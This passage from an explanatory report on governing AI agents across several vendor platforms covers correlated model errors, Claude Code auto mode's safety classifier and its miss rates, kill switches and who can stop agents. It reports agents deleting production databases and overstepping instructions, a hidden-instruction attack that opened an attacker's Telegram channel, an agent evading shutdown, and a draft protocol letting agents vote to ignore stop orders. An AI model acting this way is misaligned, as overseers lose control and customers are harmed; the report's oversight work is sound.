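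Disagreement is least useful when B and C can only accept or object to a letter, because every platform that misses a fault gives the same wrong answer by accepting it. The insurer could instead have B and C each calculate the payment from the claim file without seeing A's draft, and then compare the amounts. Two separate arithmetic mistakes are unlikely to produce the same figure. This wouldn't help in the water-damage case if the file contained only the old policy, since all three platforms would base their calculations on its outdated limit of €2,000. B and C would need to look up the current policy themselves.

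The Colombian test had a similar problem. Some of its hardest questions depended on a particular official document that the models didn't have. None of the 15 models could make up for the missing document, and a person reviewing their answers would have needed it too.

Two other studies are closer to what B and C do, which is find faults. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the best outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than from the difference between the models. The two kinds of review did find partly different errors, with both finding only 41% of the errors that at least one found.

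Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave every system the same evidence on 300 claims. One small model judged 186 of them correctly. Asking it five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, raised that to 196. A more elaborate method scored 195 at a similar cost. In that method, some model calls proposed findings, another audited them, and the audited verdict replaced the small model's wherever the audit reached one. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the audited verdicts more accurate or more independent of the small model's.

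In that study, repeating one model worked as well as a more complex arrangement, and mixing model families added no measurable benefit. Liu's test is evidence that mixing can help, but on problems where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. The insurer should therefore choose its second checker by testing candidates on its own letters, because a different vendor is weak evidence that the errors will differ.

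Disagreement can still help decide how much checking a case needs. Liu ran two models on every problem and called on the other two only when the first pair disagreed. On one mathematics test, this matched the accuracy of the full panel with an average of 2.2 calls per problem instead of four. The share of problems that went to the full panel ranged from 3% for school mathematics to 60–70% for the hardest tests. If a person replaced the extra models, their workload would rise just as steeply as cases got harder.

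### What kind of disagreement is it?

Models can disagree for different reasons, which a vote count doesn't show. For example, B might flag a letter because it has found a newer policy, while C approves it under the old one. The handler can settle that by looking up the dates. But if both platforms have the right policy and disagree about whether a slow leak counts as "sudden" damage, the handler has to interpret the contract.

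Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tested a way to separate such cases in online moderation. Five copies of one model judged whether to remove a post, each with instructions to emphasise a different concern, such as harm or free expression. Software compared the similarity of their written reasons as well as their decisions. This gives four groups:

| | Same decision | Different decisions |
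|---|---|---|
| Similar reasons | A candidate for automatic handling | Possibly a conflict of values, and a strong candidate for human review |
| Different reasons | A decision that several lines of reasoning support | Possibly missing context, unclear content or noise |

The test used 1,000 posts that several people had already rated for hate speech, and the aim was to predict which posts those people had disagreed about most. Given one highly disputed post and one other, the method ranked the disputed one higher 72% of the time. A measure based only on how the five votes split did so 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

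This modest improvement concerns disagreement among people, not errors. The method would be more relevant to disputed wording in an insurance policy than to a wrong amount. All five agents also ran on the same model, so they could make the same mistakes. Only 41 of the 1,000 posts were in the group that Wawer and Chudziak consider candidates for automatic handling, so an organisation that automated only those would save its reviewers very little work.

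Models can also disagree about how to describe a case when they agree on the outcome. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four models classify 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. On a sample that people had labelled, each model identified support or opposition correctly about 93% to 96% of the time, but the models produced very different lists of the commenters' arguments. An official who compared only the models' accuracy would have missed that the choice of model changed which arguments appeared in the summary.

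Najera and colleagues sorted the comments by whether the models agreed fully, split between two themes, split among three or more, or disagreed about whether a comment expressed support or opposition. When they made the models choose from 17 categories written by experts, the deepest disagreements disappeared. They argue that the fixed list hid the disagreements without resolving them. The same could happen if B and C can answer only "accept" or "object". Requiring each platform to give a short reason and the clause it relied on would show the handler more of how they differ.

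### What do people do with conflicting AI answers?

Disagreement between models helps only if the person who sees it makes a better decision. In an experiment reported in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions about income, reoffending and dating, first alone and then after seeing advice from several AIs. With three AIs, accuracy improved in most cases, whether the AIs agreed or not. With five AIs that were almost evenly split, accuracy didn't improve significantly in any task.

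A near-even split may show that a case is hard without helping the reviewer resolve it. Seeing the clause each platform relied on would help the insurer's handler more than seeing only the vote count.

When all five AIs agreed, participants did well by following them because the shared predictions were highly accurate. The experiment therefore can't show how people respond when a unanimous panel is wrong. Unanimous errors are the dangerous case for a checkpoint, because a handler may check a letter with two ticks less closely than a letter with one.

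People seem to treat agreement as evidence. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), participants saw ten answers from one model to the same question. Some took consistent answers as a sign that the model was right, and one said the repetition gave "a little bit more confirmation". Because repeated answers from one model share many of the same errors, their agreement can be much weaker evidence than it appears.

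Najera and colleagues' study is a small example of disagreement prompting new thought. One person labelled 40 comments, saw the labels from all four models, and could then revise their own. The revisions often introduced an interpretation that none of the models had suggested. With one participant and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the revisions came from seeing the models' labels or from rereading the comments.

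### Finding errors that the models agree on

Reviewers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer, because the models' answers contradict each other. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and two models that do so share an error. The number of these cases is a guaranteed minimum for false agreement.

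The method misses consistent errors. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look exactly like correct ones. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of false agreements in written answers, depending on the dataset. In the water-damage case, B and C would have passed the test, because both would have said that the policy pays at most €2,000 and denied that it pays more.

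Another approach ranks the claims that both models accept by how confident the models are. When Gorbett and colleagues selected the least confident 10%, about 23% of those claims were false, compared with 10% of a random selection. The ranking requires access to a model's internal activity, which customers of closed commercial models usually don't have. A detector trained on known errors worked well on similar data but much less reliably on new kinds of claims.

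*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes a risk score that requires the probability each model gives to its verdict, but not the model's internal activity. The score rises when the models are unsure, when one model's confidence doesn't fit the pattern of the others, and when verdicts change after a small alteration, such as swapping the order of two answers. In one test, the panel's majority was wrong on 23% of all items but on 6.2% of the half that the score rated safest. When four simpler measures of uncertainty were used to pick the safest half, between 7.9% and 12.9% were wrong. An insurer without access to the probabilities could still rerun each check with the documents in a different order and send a handler any letters whose verdicts change.

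The insurer can also measure false agreement directly by running old letters it knows were wrong through B and C and counting how many both accept. Unlike the tests of human reviewers, this one can use a large batch, because software doesn't get tired. A large batch helps because shared misses are rare. If both checkers accept 2 letters out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%. With 22 out of 1,000, the range is about 1.4% to 3.3%. The insurer should repeat the test whenever a vendor changes its model, since a new version may fail on different letters.

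Old letters show only the errors that somebody eventually found, so the insurer also needs to review some current letters that both platforms accepted. In the example, both platforms accept about 826 letters a day, and 2.2 of those are wrong. Even a perfect reviewer who checked a random sample of 100 each day would find one of these errors only about every four days. Repeated faults, such as an outdated template that both platforms keep accepting, will show up sooner.

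## How does a layer over several platforms compare with one platform's own safeguards?

Anthropic and OpenAI build automatic checks into their coding agents, so an organisation that uses a single platform can leave much of the checking to its vendor. A governance layer over several platforms takes more work to set up and run, so it is worth having only if it addresses problems that one vendor's safeguards don't.

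### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a language model classifier that decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many actions skip this check. Claude can read and search files freely because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, where version control lets the developer inspect and undo the changes. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and tasks that Claude hands to other agents. A user's narrow permissions, such as one for running a code formatter, still apply, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow almost any command.

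The check has two stages. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full check could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

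The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed commands, but not Claude's explanations or the material its tools return. This keeps a persuasive but wrong explanation, or an instruction hidden in a web page, from influencing the decision. A separate scan looks for hidden instructions in incoming material and warns Claude about them. But the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, it can't determine whether Claude found the job's number in a list or made it up.

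The classifier compares the agent's action with more than 20 rules about what to block, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user authorised. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. For example, one user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

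Some categories of action are off limits in auto mode, even if the user asks for them. Anthropic's example is sending code or passwords outside the organisation. To do this, a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own categories.

After a block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually requires only one more attempt and no human time. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the work returns to manual approval. If the agent is running in the background with nobody to ask, the software ends the session instead.

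A person is brought in after repeated blocks, but not when the classifier allows a dangerous action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated weak evidence, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action, as consent.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that attacked it with artificial examples. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so these rates don't estimate how often the classifier misses in ordinary use.

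### Did auto mode sessions do less harm?

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also compared real manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety software had already flagged all of these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

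Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions of each kind the software flagged. If it flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 2,625 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, each group would contain 63 seriously harmful sessions, and the rate per session would be the same in both modes. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of flagged sessions or the total in each mode, so readers can't rule out equal rates.

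Users had also chosen their own mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. If they followed Anthropic's advice to review changes to live systems themselves, the manual group contained more work in which serious damage was possible, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Session length may have had the opposite effect, since an agent that works for hours without stopping has more chances to do harm. The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, but that doesn't separate the effect of the mode from the effect of who used it and for what. The comparison is modest evidence that auto mode does no worse than typical users, but it provides little evidence about how auto mode compares with a careful reviewer.

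### No common minimum

A test that Anthropic commissioned found failure rates of 0% for Anthropic's built-in safeguard, auto mode, and 5.83% for the automatic review built into OpenAI's Codex, which OpenAI has since updated.

A common layer therefore can't rely on every platform for the same minimum protection. Suppose the fictional insurer lets platform A make small payments without approval because A's safeguard did well in the insurer's tests. It has no reason to let platform B do the same until it has tested B too. The insurer could also set its own minimum that doesn't depend on any vendor, such as holding every payment above a certain amount until a person approves it.

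Protection can vary even within one vendor's products. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Claude's Pro, Max and Team plans. It remained optional at first for Enterprise customers and for companies that use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Two departments of the same company could therefore use the same agent with different safeguards. Administrators can set one mode for the whole organisation, but they have to check again whenever a vendor changes its defaults.

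### Does dividing the work spread errors?

An organisation needs a layer over several platforms only if it divides its work between them. Most research on whether dividing work helps or hurts has used teams of agents from a single vendor.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, and gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

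The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, the best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. One agent could read the news and regulatory announcements while another searched company filings and a third studied the effect on operations. In Minecraft planning tasks, the worst kind of team scored 70% lower. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, and used up its budget on messages. Neither job needed its own agent. Over all six sets of tasks, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents on average.

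Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. Of the study's findings, this one held up best under its statistical checks. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and today's stronger models probably pass that threshold on many more tasks. An organisation that divides work among agents only to get better answers may therefore have less to gain now.

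The table gives averages for each arrangement. Context omission means that an agent failed to use a fact from earlier that it needed for the current step.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Extra computation | Context omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | None | 15.8–25.2% |
| Several agents whose answers are joined without comparison | 37.0% | 58% | 24.1% |
| Several agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 263% | 11.2% |
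| Several agents under a coordinator that checks their work | 46.3% | 285% | 8.3% |
| A coordinator, plus direct contact between the agents | 45.2% | 515% | Not given |

Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked them. These figures estimate how much extra computation the agents' coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. The researchers put the task failure rate at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

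The coordinator resembles a shared checkpoint because it receives every agent's work before combining it. It brought the completion rate back to roughly that of a single agent and greatly reduced lost context, which gives some support for bringing all the work together at one point. But the coordinator was a model, and the experiment had no human reviewers. Failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments also rose from 1.8% with a coordinator alone to 12.4% when the agents could contact one another directly as well.

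*From Spark to Fire* (2026) followed a single error through several multi-agent systems. The researchers planted it in the first agent's instructions and measured what share of the agents had adopted it after each message. In chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, the error advanced one step at a time, so an early checkpoint can protect the agents after it. In the researchers' model, an agent that receives the error from several neighbours becomes more likely to adopt it. A group in which every agent talks to every other has no such obvious place for a checkpoint.

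### What a built-in check can't know

Context can disappear even inside a single product. When Claude hands part of a task to another agent, that agent receives Claude's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so anything that fits the instruction looks as if the user had authorised it. Anthropic's auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the handoff, while the user's own words are still available. It also reviews everything the second agent did before the results come back. If the review finds a problem, auto mode still returns the results, but with a warning.

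When work moves to another company's platform, neither vendor's safeguard covers the work on both platforms. Platform B's safeguard can check whether B's actions fit the request that platform A sent, but it can't check that request against the original claim unless a common layer keeps the claim attached to the case.

Built-in safeguards of this kind are also designed to catch unauthorised actions, whereas the insurer worries most about incorrect results. Auto mode checks whether the user authorised an action, and in the water-damage case the insurer had authorised A to send the letter, which would go to the right customer through the usual channel. A classifier built like auto mode's would never receive the expired policy, because a tool had fetched it. It would probably let the letter through, which would be correct by its own standard. To find the error, the insurer has to design its own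 check on whether the result is correct.

The vendor has an advantage because its safeguards can use information from inside the product. For instance, before Claude discards changes to code, auto mode's classifier receives a list of any work the developer has not yet saved to the project's history. Before Claude uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public or private. An outside layer would have to get these details through whatever connection the vendor offers.

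### Rules, workload and cost

By default, auto mode trusts only the project the user is working in. A company has to list its other trusted services, such as its own cloud storage. With three platforms, it may have to write that list three times, in three formats, and update every copy whenever a service changes. A layer lets it write the list once, if every platform's work passes through the layer.

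*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a partial version of such a layer at Gusto, a technology company that serves small businesses. Gusto routes its agents' requests to many of their tools through a single gateway, which inspects the requests and limits what the agents may do before auto mode makes its own decision. A gateway like this could apply the same rules to any vendor's agent that used it, but it would not inspect or limit requests that reached the same tools by another route.

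Built-in checks save reviewers a lot of time. According to Vorwerck, who writes for Anthropic, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default. By Gusto's own count, about 10% of its sessions included a block. A shared layer adds reviews because it is meant to send some cases to a person. It can offset some of this extra work by combining the platforms' separate prompts into one queue, so nobody has to answer three requests about the same letter.

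The vendor's safeguard is also cheaper at first. Auto mode needs a little extra computation for each action it checks, and Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for that computation in August 2026. An organisation with its own layer has to connect each platform, train staff to use the layer, and repair the connections when a vendor changes its product. If it also runs several agents on one task, it pays for the extra computation shown in the table above.

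### Dependence on one vendor

These savings last only as long as the organisation can stay with its vendor. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, so Kim, Gu and colleagues had to leave it out of two of the six sets of tasks in their study. A company whose claims process relied on that model would have had to move the work to another model and test everything again.

Italy's draft guidelines for buying AI treat such dependence as a risk that public bodies should reduce. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), which sets technical guidelines for the country's public administration, consulted on the draft from 12 March to 11 April 2026 (AgID, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2026). The draft, *Bozza di linee guida per il procurement di IA nella Pubblica Amministrazione* (2026), advises public bodies to prefer systems in which different models, tools and pipelines can work side by side,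 so that the system doesn't depend on a single instance of a model or a single technical pipeline. AgID expects this to make the whole system more reliable, let the administration adapt as technology changes, and reduce lock-in, where replacing a supplier is impossible or too expensive.

The newsletter interweave named the idea in *Italy's multiplicity principle*, after an interview with AgID's director general, Mario Nobile, who said that "the future will be multiplicity". AgID's guidelines on adopting AI are a separate document. AgID published the final version on 9 November 2026, according to *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA, ecco le linee guida AgID* (Maci, 2026).

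The procurement draft turns the idea into terms a buyer can ask for. The models should be separable from the orchestrator, the software that directs work between models, data and tools. Contracts should give the administration access to the orchestrator's settings, the return of its data in open formats, and help moving to another supplier. The administration should also have a fallback if a component fails. One sample clause would require the system to run on ordinary processors if specialised AI chips were unavailable.

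AgID argues that the cost of a simple proprietary system rises later because the administration has to go back to the same supplier for every change, though it acknowledges that such a system can look cheaper at the start. It therefore wants buyers to compare costs over the system's whole life, including staff training and the eventual move to another system.

The case for using several suppliers is stronger as protection against a vendor failing, raising its prices or withdrawing a product than as a way to get more accurate answers. The evidence on correlated errors weakens the case for accuracy, as does a small trial by Kim, Gu and colleagues of 13 mixed teams, some of which combined models from different vendors. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams without a coordinator scored 2 points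 higher, mostly because of the stronger model in the mix.

A second contract doesn't guarantee that an organisation can switch, either. Staff must know how to use the replacement, and somebody must have tested it on the organisation's own work. interweave points out that most public administrations are still developing the skills these guidelines call for.

An organisation can become locked in to the governance layer itself. AgID names proprietary orchestrators that the customer can't replace as a frequent cause of lock-in. The same could happen with Microsoft's Agent 365 or with Agent HQ from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. A company that kept all its rules and review history in one of them might change model vendors easily and still be tied to Microsoft. It should ask the layer's supplier for the same things it asks of a model supplier, above all the right to export its rules and records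 in a usable format.

### When does each approach fit?

One platform's own safeguards are enough for much everyday work. They suit a team that uses one product for tasks whose results it can test and undo, where the main danger is that the agent will do more than it was asked. They also suit work whose steps depend closely on one another, since dividing it may make the results worse.

The case for a common layer is stronger when one platform acts on another's output, when a wrong result would reach somebody outside the organisation, or when the work must continue after a vendor fails. The organisation also needs authority over the agents involved. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance and distinguish it from two harder settings. Under "federated governance", several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules that none can change alone. In "open environments",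 such as the public internet, there is no central authority. If an insurer's agent negotiates with a repair company's agent, the insurer's layer covers only the insurer's side of the conversation.

Most organisations with several platforms will probably want a mixed design, in which built-in checks handle routine actions and people handle the rest. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a similar prototype. A small model approved the routine actions, about 90% of them all, and sent the sensitive ones to a person through Slack. Zhou now uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out.

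Vorwerck found similar exceptions elsewhere. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode before changing live infrastructure and checks every action by hand. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the manager of platform engineering has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for its own website, and the accounts don't include a count of the errors that got through. They show that people can work this way day to day, but not that the mixed design is safer than the alternatives.

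At the insurer, each platform's own safeguard could cover reading claim files, running calculations and saving drafts. The common layer would send refusals and large shortfalls to a claims handler even when no safeguard had flagged them. If the insurer involved a person only after a platform flagged a problem, as auto mode does, the €2,000 letter would go out without anyone reading it.

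## Who can stop the work, and does the stop reach every platform?

A checkpoint protects the customer only if the handler's rejection changes what the platforms do next. Suppose a handler at the fictional insurer rejects the €2,000 letter. Platform A's agent may hold back the letter but still send the payment, or carry on with 40 other letters that contain the same mistake. The handler then needs a wider stop and must know which platforms it will reach.

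### What a stop can halt

Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools, roll back actions or switch the work to manual. They warn that without these powers, people can approve actions but can't meaningfully intervene. The powers differ in how much of the work they halt.

| Kind of stop | At the insurer | What may continue |
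|---|---|---|
| Refusing one action | A handler rejects a letter. | Other letters with the same fault |
| Pausing a workflow | No more letters go out until somebody restarts the run. | Payments that have already left, and A's other tasks |
| Withdrawing credentials | A's agent loses its access to the mail and payment systems. | The agent itself, which may ask another agent to act for it |
| Reversing completed steps | The insurer cancels a payment and sends a corrected letter. | Whatever the customer did after reading the first letter |
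| Shutting off a platform | Platform A stops all its work. | Platforms B and C, and requests that A has already sent elsewhere |

Software can also trigger a stop. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tests a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause that waits for a person, and a breaker for agents stuck in a loop. These controls don't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but each reacts only to what it measures, so a spending ceiling would not react to letters that offer customers too little.

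### Two deleted databases

Some damage happens too fast for anyone to interrupt. In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database, according to an account on X that Reid and colleagues cite. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar report from spring 2026, in which an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds. The owner couldn't recover the backups because the same credentials gave access to both the database and the backups.

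The evidence for both incidents comes from public accounts by individuals, which show that such failures happen but not how often. As Reid and colleagues point out, the public mostly hears about the dramatic cases.

Even someone watching that session would have had only nine seconds to notice the deletion, understand it and stop it. A checkpoint before the deletion would have given them more time. Jarmak recommends that agents have read-only access by default and get permission to make changes only for one named operation, on one target, for a limited time. No credential within the agent's reach should be able to delete the backups. She warns that the agent's reach includes indirect routes, such as retrieving a stored administrator password or asking a helper service to delete them.

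### Does the checkpoint bind?

Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review. In an advisory review, the system records the reviewer's rejection, but the action can still go ahead. An effective gate blocks a rejected action, because the software that carries it out depends on the reviewer's decision. Her test is "Can the person stop or alter this exact action?" If a handler corrects a payment from €2,000 to €6,500, the system must pay the corrected amount. If the agent changes the payee after the handler has approved the payment, the new version needs a new approval.

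Jarmak's own system failed this test. She had built a queue to hold decisions that an agent wasn't allowed to make, but an audit found that some scripts went ahead when a required component was missing, and that commands could run without the validation the queue was supposed to enforce. The system could therefore report having an approval step even when an action bypassed the person. A GitHub review request is also only advisory unless the repository requires approval before a merge.

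Jarmak also adopts four conditions for effective human oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must be able to change the outcome, see the relevant evidence, decide without a forced default or an impossible workload, and intend to do the job. A claims handler who can reject a letter but sees only its text meets the first condition but not the second.

Jarmak would test a checkpoint in a contained environment, where a failure can do no damage. Testers would reject an action, let a request time out, reuse an old approval, remove each component in turn and try other routes to the same result. A rejected action must fail by every route. She acknowledges that she has no strong evidence on which human gates work, so each organisation has to test its own. The EU's AI Act calls for high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but a button can also fail this test.

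One way to make a checkpoint binding is to withhold a key that the action needs. *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance* describes this approach. It is an individual's proposal on a website hosted by the European Commission, not Commission policy. The AI system may produce an output, but a separate system holds the key, signature or token the output needs to take effect. That system checks the conditions just before the effect becomes irreversible, for example before a payment settles.

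The insurer's bank could refuse any payment instruction that lacks a signature from the governance layer. This would work whichever vendor's agent wrote the instruction, even if the agent ignored a rejection, because it still wouldn't have the signature. But the check covers only actions that require a signature, so platform A can still email a customer the wrong amount if its emails don't need one.

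The system that holds the keys can also fail or come under attack. Remy Wehrung, commenting on the proposal, objects that a central authority would be a single point of failure and suggests a shared ledger instead. The proposal doesn't include a trial of either design.

### How a stop gets lost between platforms

An agent may start other agents and give them parts of the task. If somebody shuts down the first agent, the others may keep running with no supervisor. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent that is shut down also signal the agents it started to stop. They also recommend time limits, after which an agent shuts itself down, and caps on how many agents can run and the resources they can use. With a 30-minute limit, an agent that misses the signal can continue for no more than 30 minutes. However, a short limit also interrupts legitimate long tasks.

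A shutdown signal sent from one vendor's platform to another's helps only if the receiving platform accepts it. If platform B ignores shutdown orders from platform A, the governance layer has to send B a separate order, which requires a list of the agents running on each platform.

Actions may remain in a queue after the agent that created them has stopped. Jarmak explains the problem using Chubby, a Google service that gives programs temporary permission to use a shared resource. When one program's permission expires, Chubby can give permission to another. But the first program may still be running, and a request it sent earlier may still be on its way.

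The system that receives the request therefore has to check whether the permission is still current. Chubby supports this with a number that changes whenever permission passes to a new holder. If the current number is 8, the receiving system can reject a delayed request marked 7. The insurer could do the same by changing the number whenever it pauses a run, so that its mail and payment systems reject anything platform A queued before the pause.

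An agent can also act on withdrawn permission because it checked that permission too early. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, a manager lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a purchase above the new limit.

One recommendation is to renew authorisation at every privileged step, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. The check must also consider who is asking. An agent that has lost its credentials may ask another agent that still has credentials to carry out the action, and the second agent may treat the request as proof of permission. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Withdrawing platform A's access to payments therefore achieves little if platform B will still make payments at A's request.

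### Where the organisation's reach ends

Stop controls work best when one organisation governs all the platforms, because it can require them to accept its stop orders and can test whether they do.

Under federated governance, several organisations share a set of rules, but each can stop only its own agents. Once a supplier has accepted an order, the buyer can't cancel it alone. As Reid and colleagues explain, the buyer has to rely on the supplier's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or the law, all of which are much slower than the agents. The company with the mistaken $20,000 limit would have to use the marketplace's dispute process.

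The shared framework can provide stops that its members lack. For example, it can impose a clearance period in which either side may cancel a deal before it becomes final. A marketplace can automatically suspend agents whose prices rise together suspiciously. The operator of the AI Village banned o3 after it had spread false information for months, but a ban like this covers only the operator's own platform.

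A regulator might have the authority to stop the work at individual firms. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the central bank was considering this for trading.

In an open environment, such as the public internet, nobody can order every agent to stop. An organisation can shut down its own agent and refuse to deal with others. But Reid and colleagues note that if it withdraws its own agent's credentials, it has no reliable way to tell everyone who might still accept them. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem but don't suit agents that run for a long time.

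If an agent copied itself, obtained computing power and evaded shutdown, the organisation that deployed it could limit the damage with caps on spending and on the number of copies, but only if it had set those caps beforehand.

An organisation can enter an open environment without realising it. Security researchers at Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent set up a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker on Telegram. If the organisation then closed its own chat service, the attacker's connection could stay open. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting agents to a list of approved connections, so that the organisation also knows which connections a stop has to cover.

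### Who should hold the power?

An organisation can let any reviewer stop the work, give that power to one named owner, or require several people to agree. Jarmak warns that organisations often blame whoever approved an action or happened to be on call, even if that person had no effective way to stop it. To stop an action, a person needs authority, information, working tools and enough time. Jarmak would either provide whatever is missing or move the responsibility to somebody who has all four.

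*AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) proposes joint control for the widest stops. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft has one author and was intended only to be informational, and its January 2026 version expired on 30 July. An organisation can borrow its ideas, but it is not an established standard that vendors have to follow.

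Under this draft, an operator can stop its own agent, and a regional authority can order an agent to shut down. To shut down a whole fleet, such as every medium-risk agent in a region, the authority needs signatures from more than one region. This makes it harder for one compromised or malicious authority to cause a mass shutdown. The draft also requires joint human approval, for example by three of five reviewers, for risky updates to an agent.

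Joint control protects against misuse, but it can delay an urgent stop. Suppose five people can each respond within five minutes, with a probability of 90% during the day and 50% at night. If their availability is independent, the chance of getting a stop order within five minutes is:

| Who must agree | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| One named owner | 90% | 50% |
| Any one of the five | More than 99.9% | 97% |
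| Any three of the five | 99% | 50% |
| All five | 59% | 3% |

When speed matters and a mistaken stop does little harm, it is much safer to let several people each stop the work on their own. Restarting is usually less urgent, so it can require more agreement. In Aylward's draft, an agent that has shut down needs a token from the authority before it can restart, and the authority may attach conditions, such as installing a security fix. The insurer could let any handler pause the letters, let only the claims manager or a deputy shut off a platform, and require two people to approve a restart.

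Aylward also lets high-risk agents resist a stop. If they receive a properly signed order that looks abnormal, such as one that would shut down a hospital, they vote on it. If more than 75% reject the order, the fleet ignores it, enters a restricted mode and alerts a human board. This protects against an attacker who has taken over the authority, but it also lets the agents overrule a legitimate order. If they all run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and the 75% threshold would add little protection.

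The draft also defines restricted mode inconsistently. In one passage, an agent in this mode may only communicate with the authority, but in another it may also carry out safe operations approved in advance. Under the stricter definition, the hospital's agents would stop nearly all their work even after voting not to.

### When nobody answers

An unanswered request shouldn't count as approved, but waiting can also do harm. A family whose home has flooded may need money for a hotel that night. If no one answers within 30 minutes, the insurer could pass the request to a deputy. It could also have a standing rule that allows a small emergency payment.

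Jarmak accepts emergency exceptions if the organisation records who was responsible, why they acted, what the exception covered and what must follow. Otherwise, people under pressure will start to treat the checkpoint as optional. She also says every escalation needs a named person to decide it and a defined event that restarts the work. Without them, a case may stay on hold indefinitely.

If platform A loses contact with the governance layer, it can't receive a stop order. Hemingway recommends that agents "fail closed", which means they stop when the control system fails.

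Aylward's draft bases how long an agent may work offline on its risk tier. Agents in the two lowest tiers may work offline indefinitely. Medium-risk agents, such as trading bots, may continue for an hour using stored approvals. High-risk agents must enter restricted mode after five minutes, and those in the most restricted tier can't work offline at all.

A one-hour grace period lets work continue through a short network fault, but a stop order may not arrive during that hour. If the insurer sends its 1,000 letters evenly over eight hours, platform A could send 125 of them in that time. When a platform doesn't confirm a stop, the insurer should assume it is still running and block its access to systems the insurer controls, such as the mail server.

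### The cost of needless stops

Even an accurate alarm can cause many needless stops if most actions are safe. Jarmak calculates that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. Whether the organisation should stop each time depends on what a pause costs and what it might prevent:

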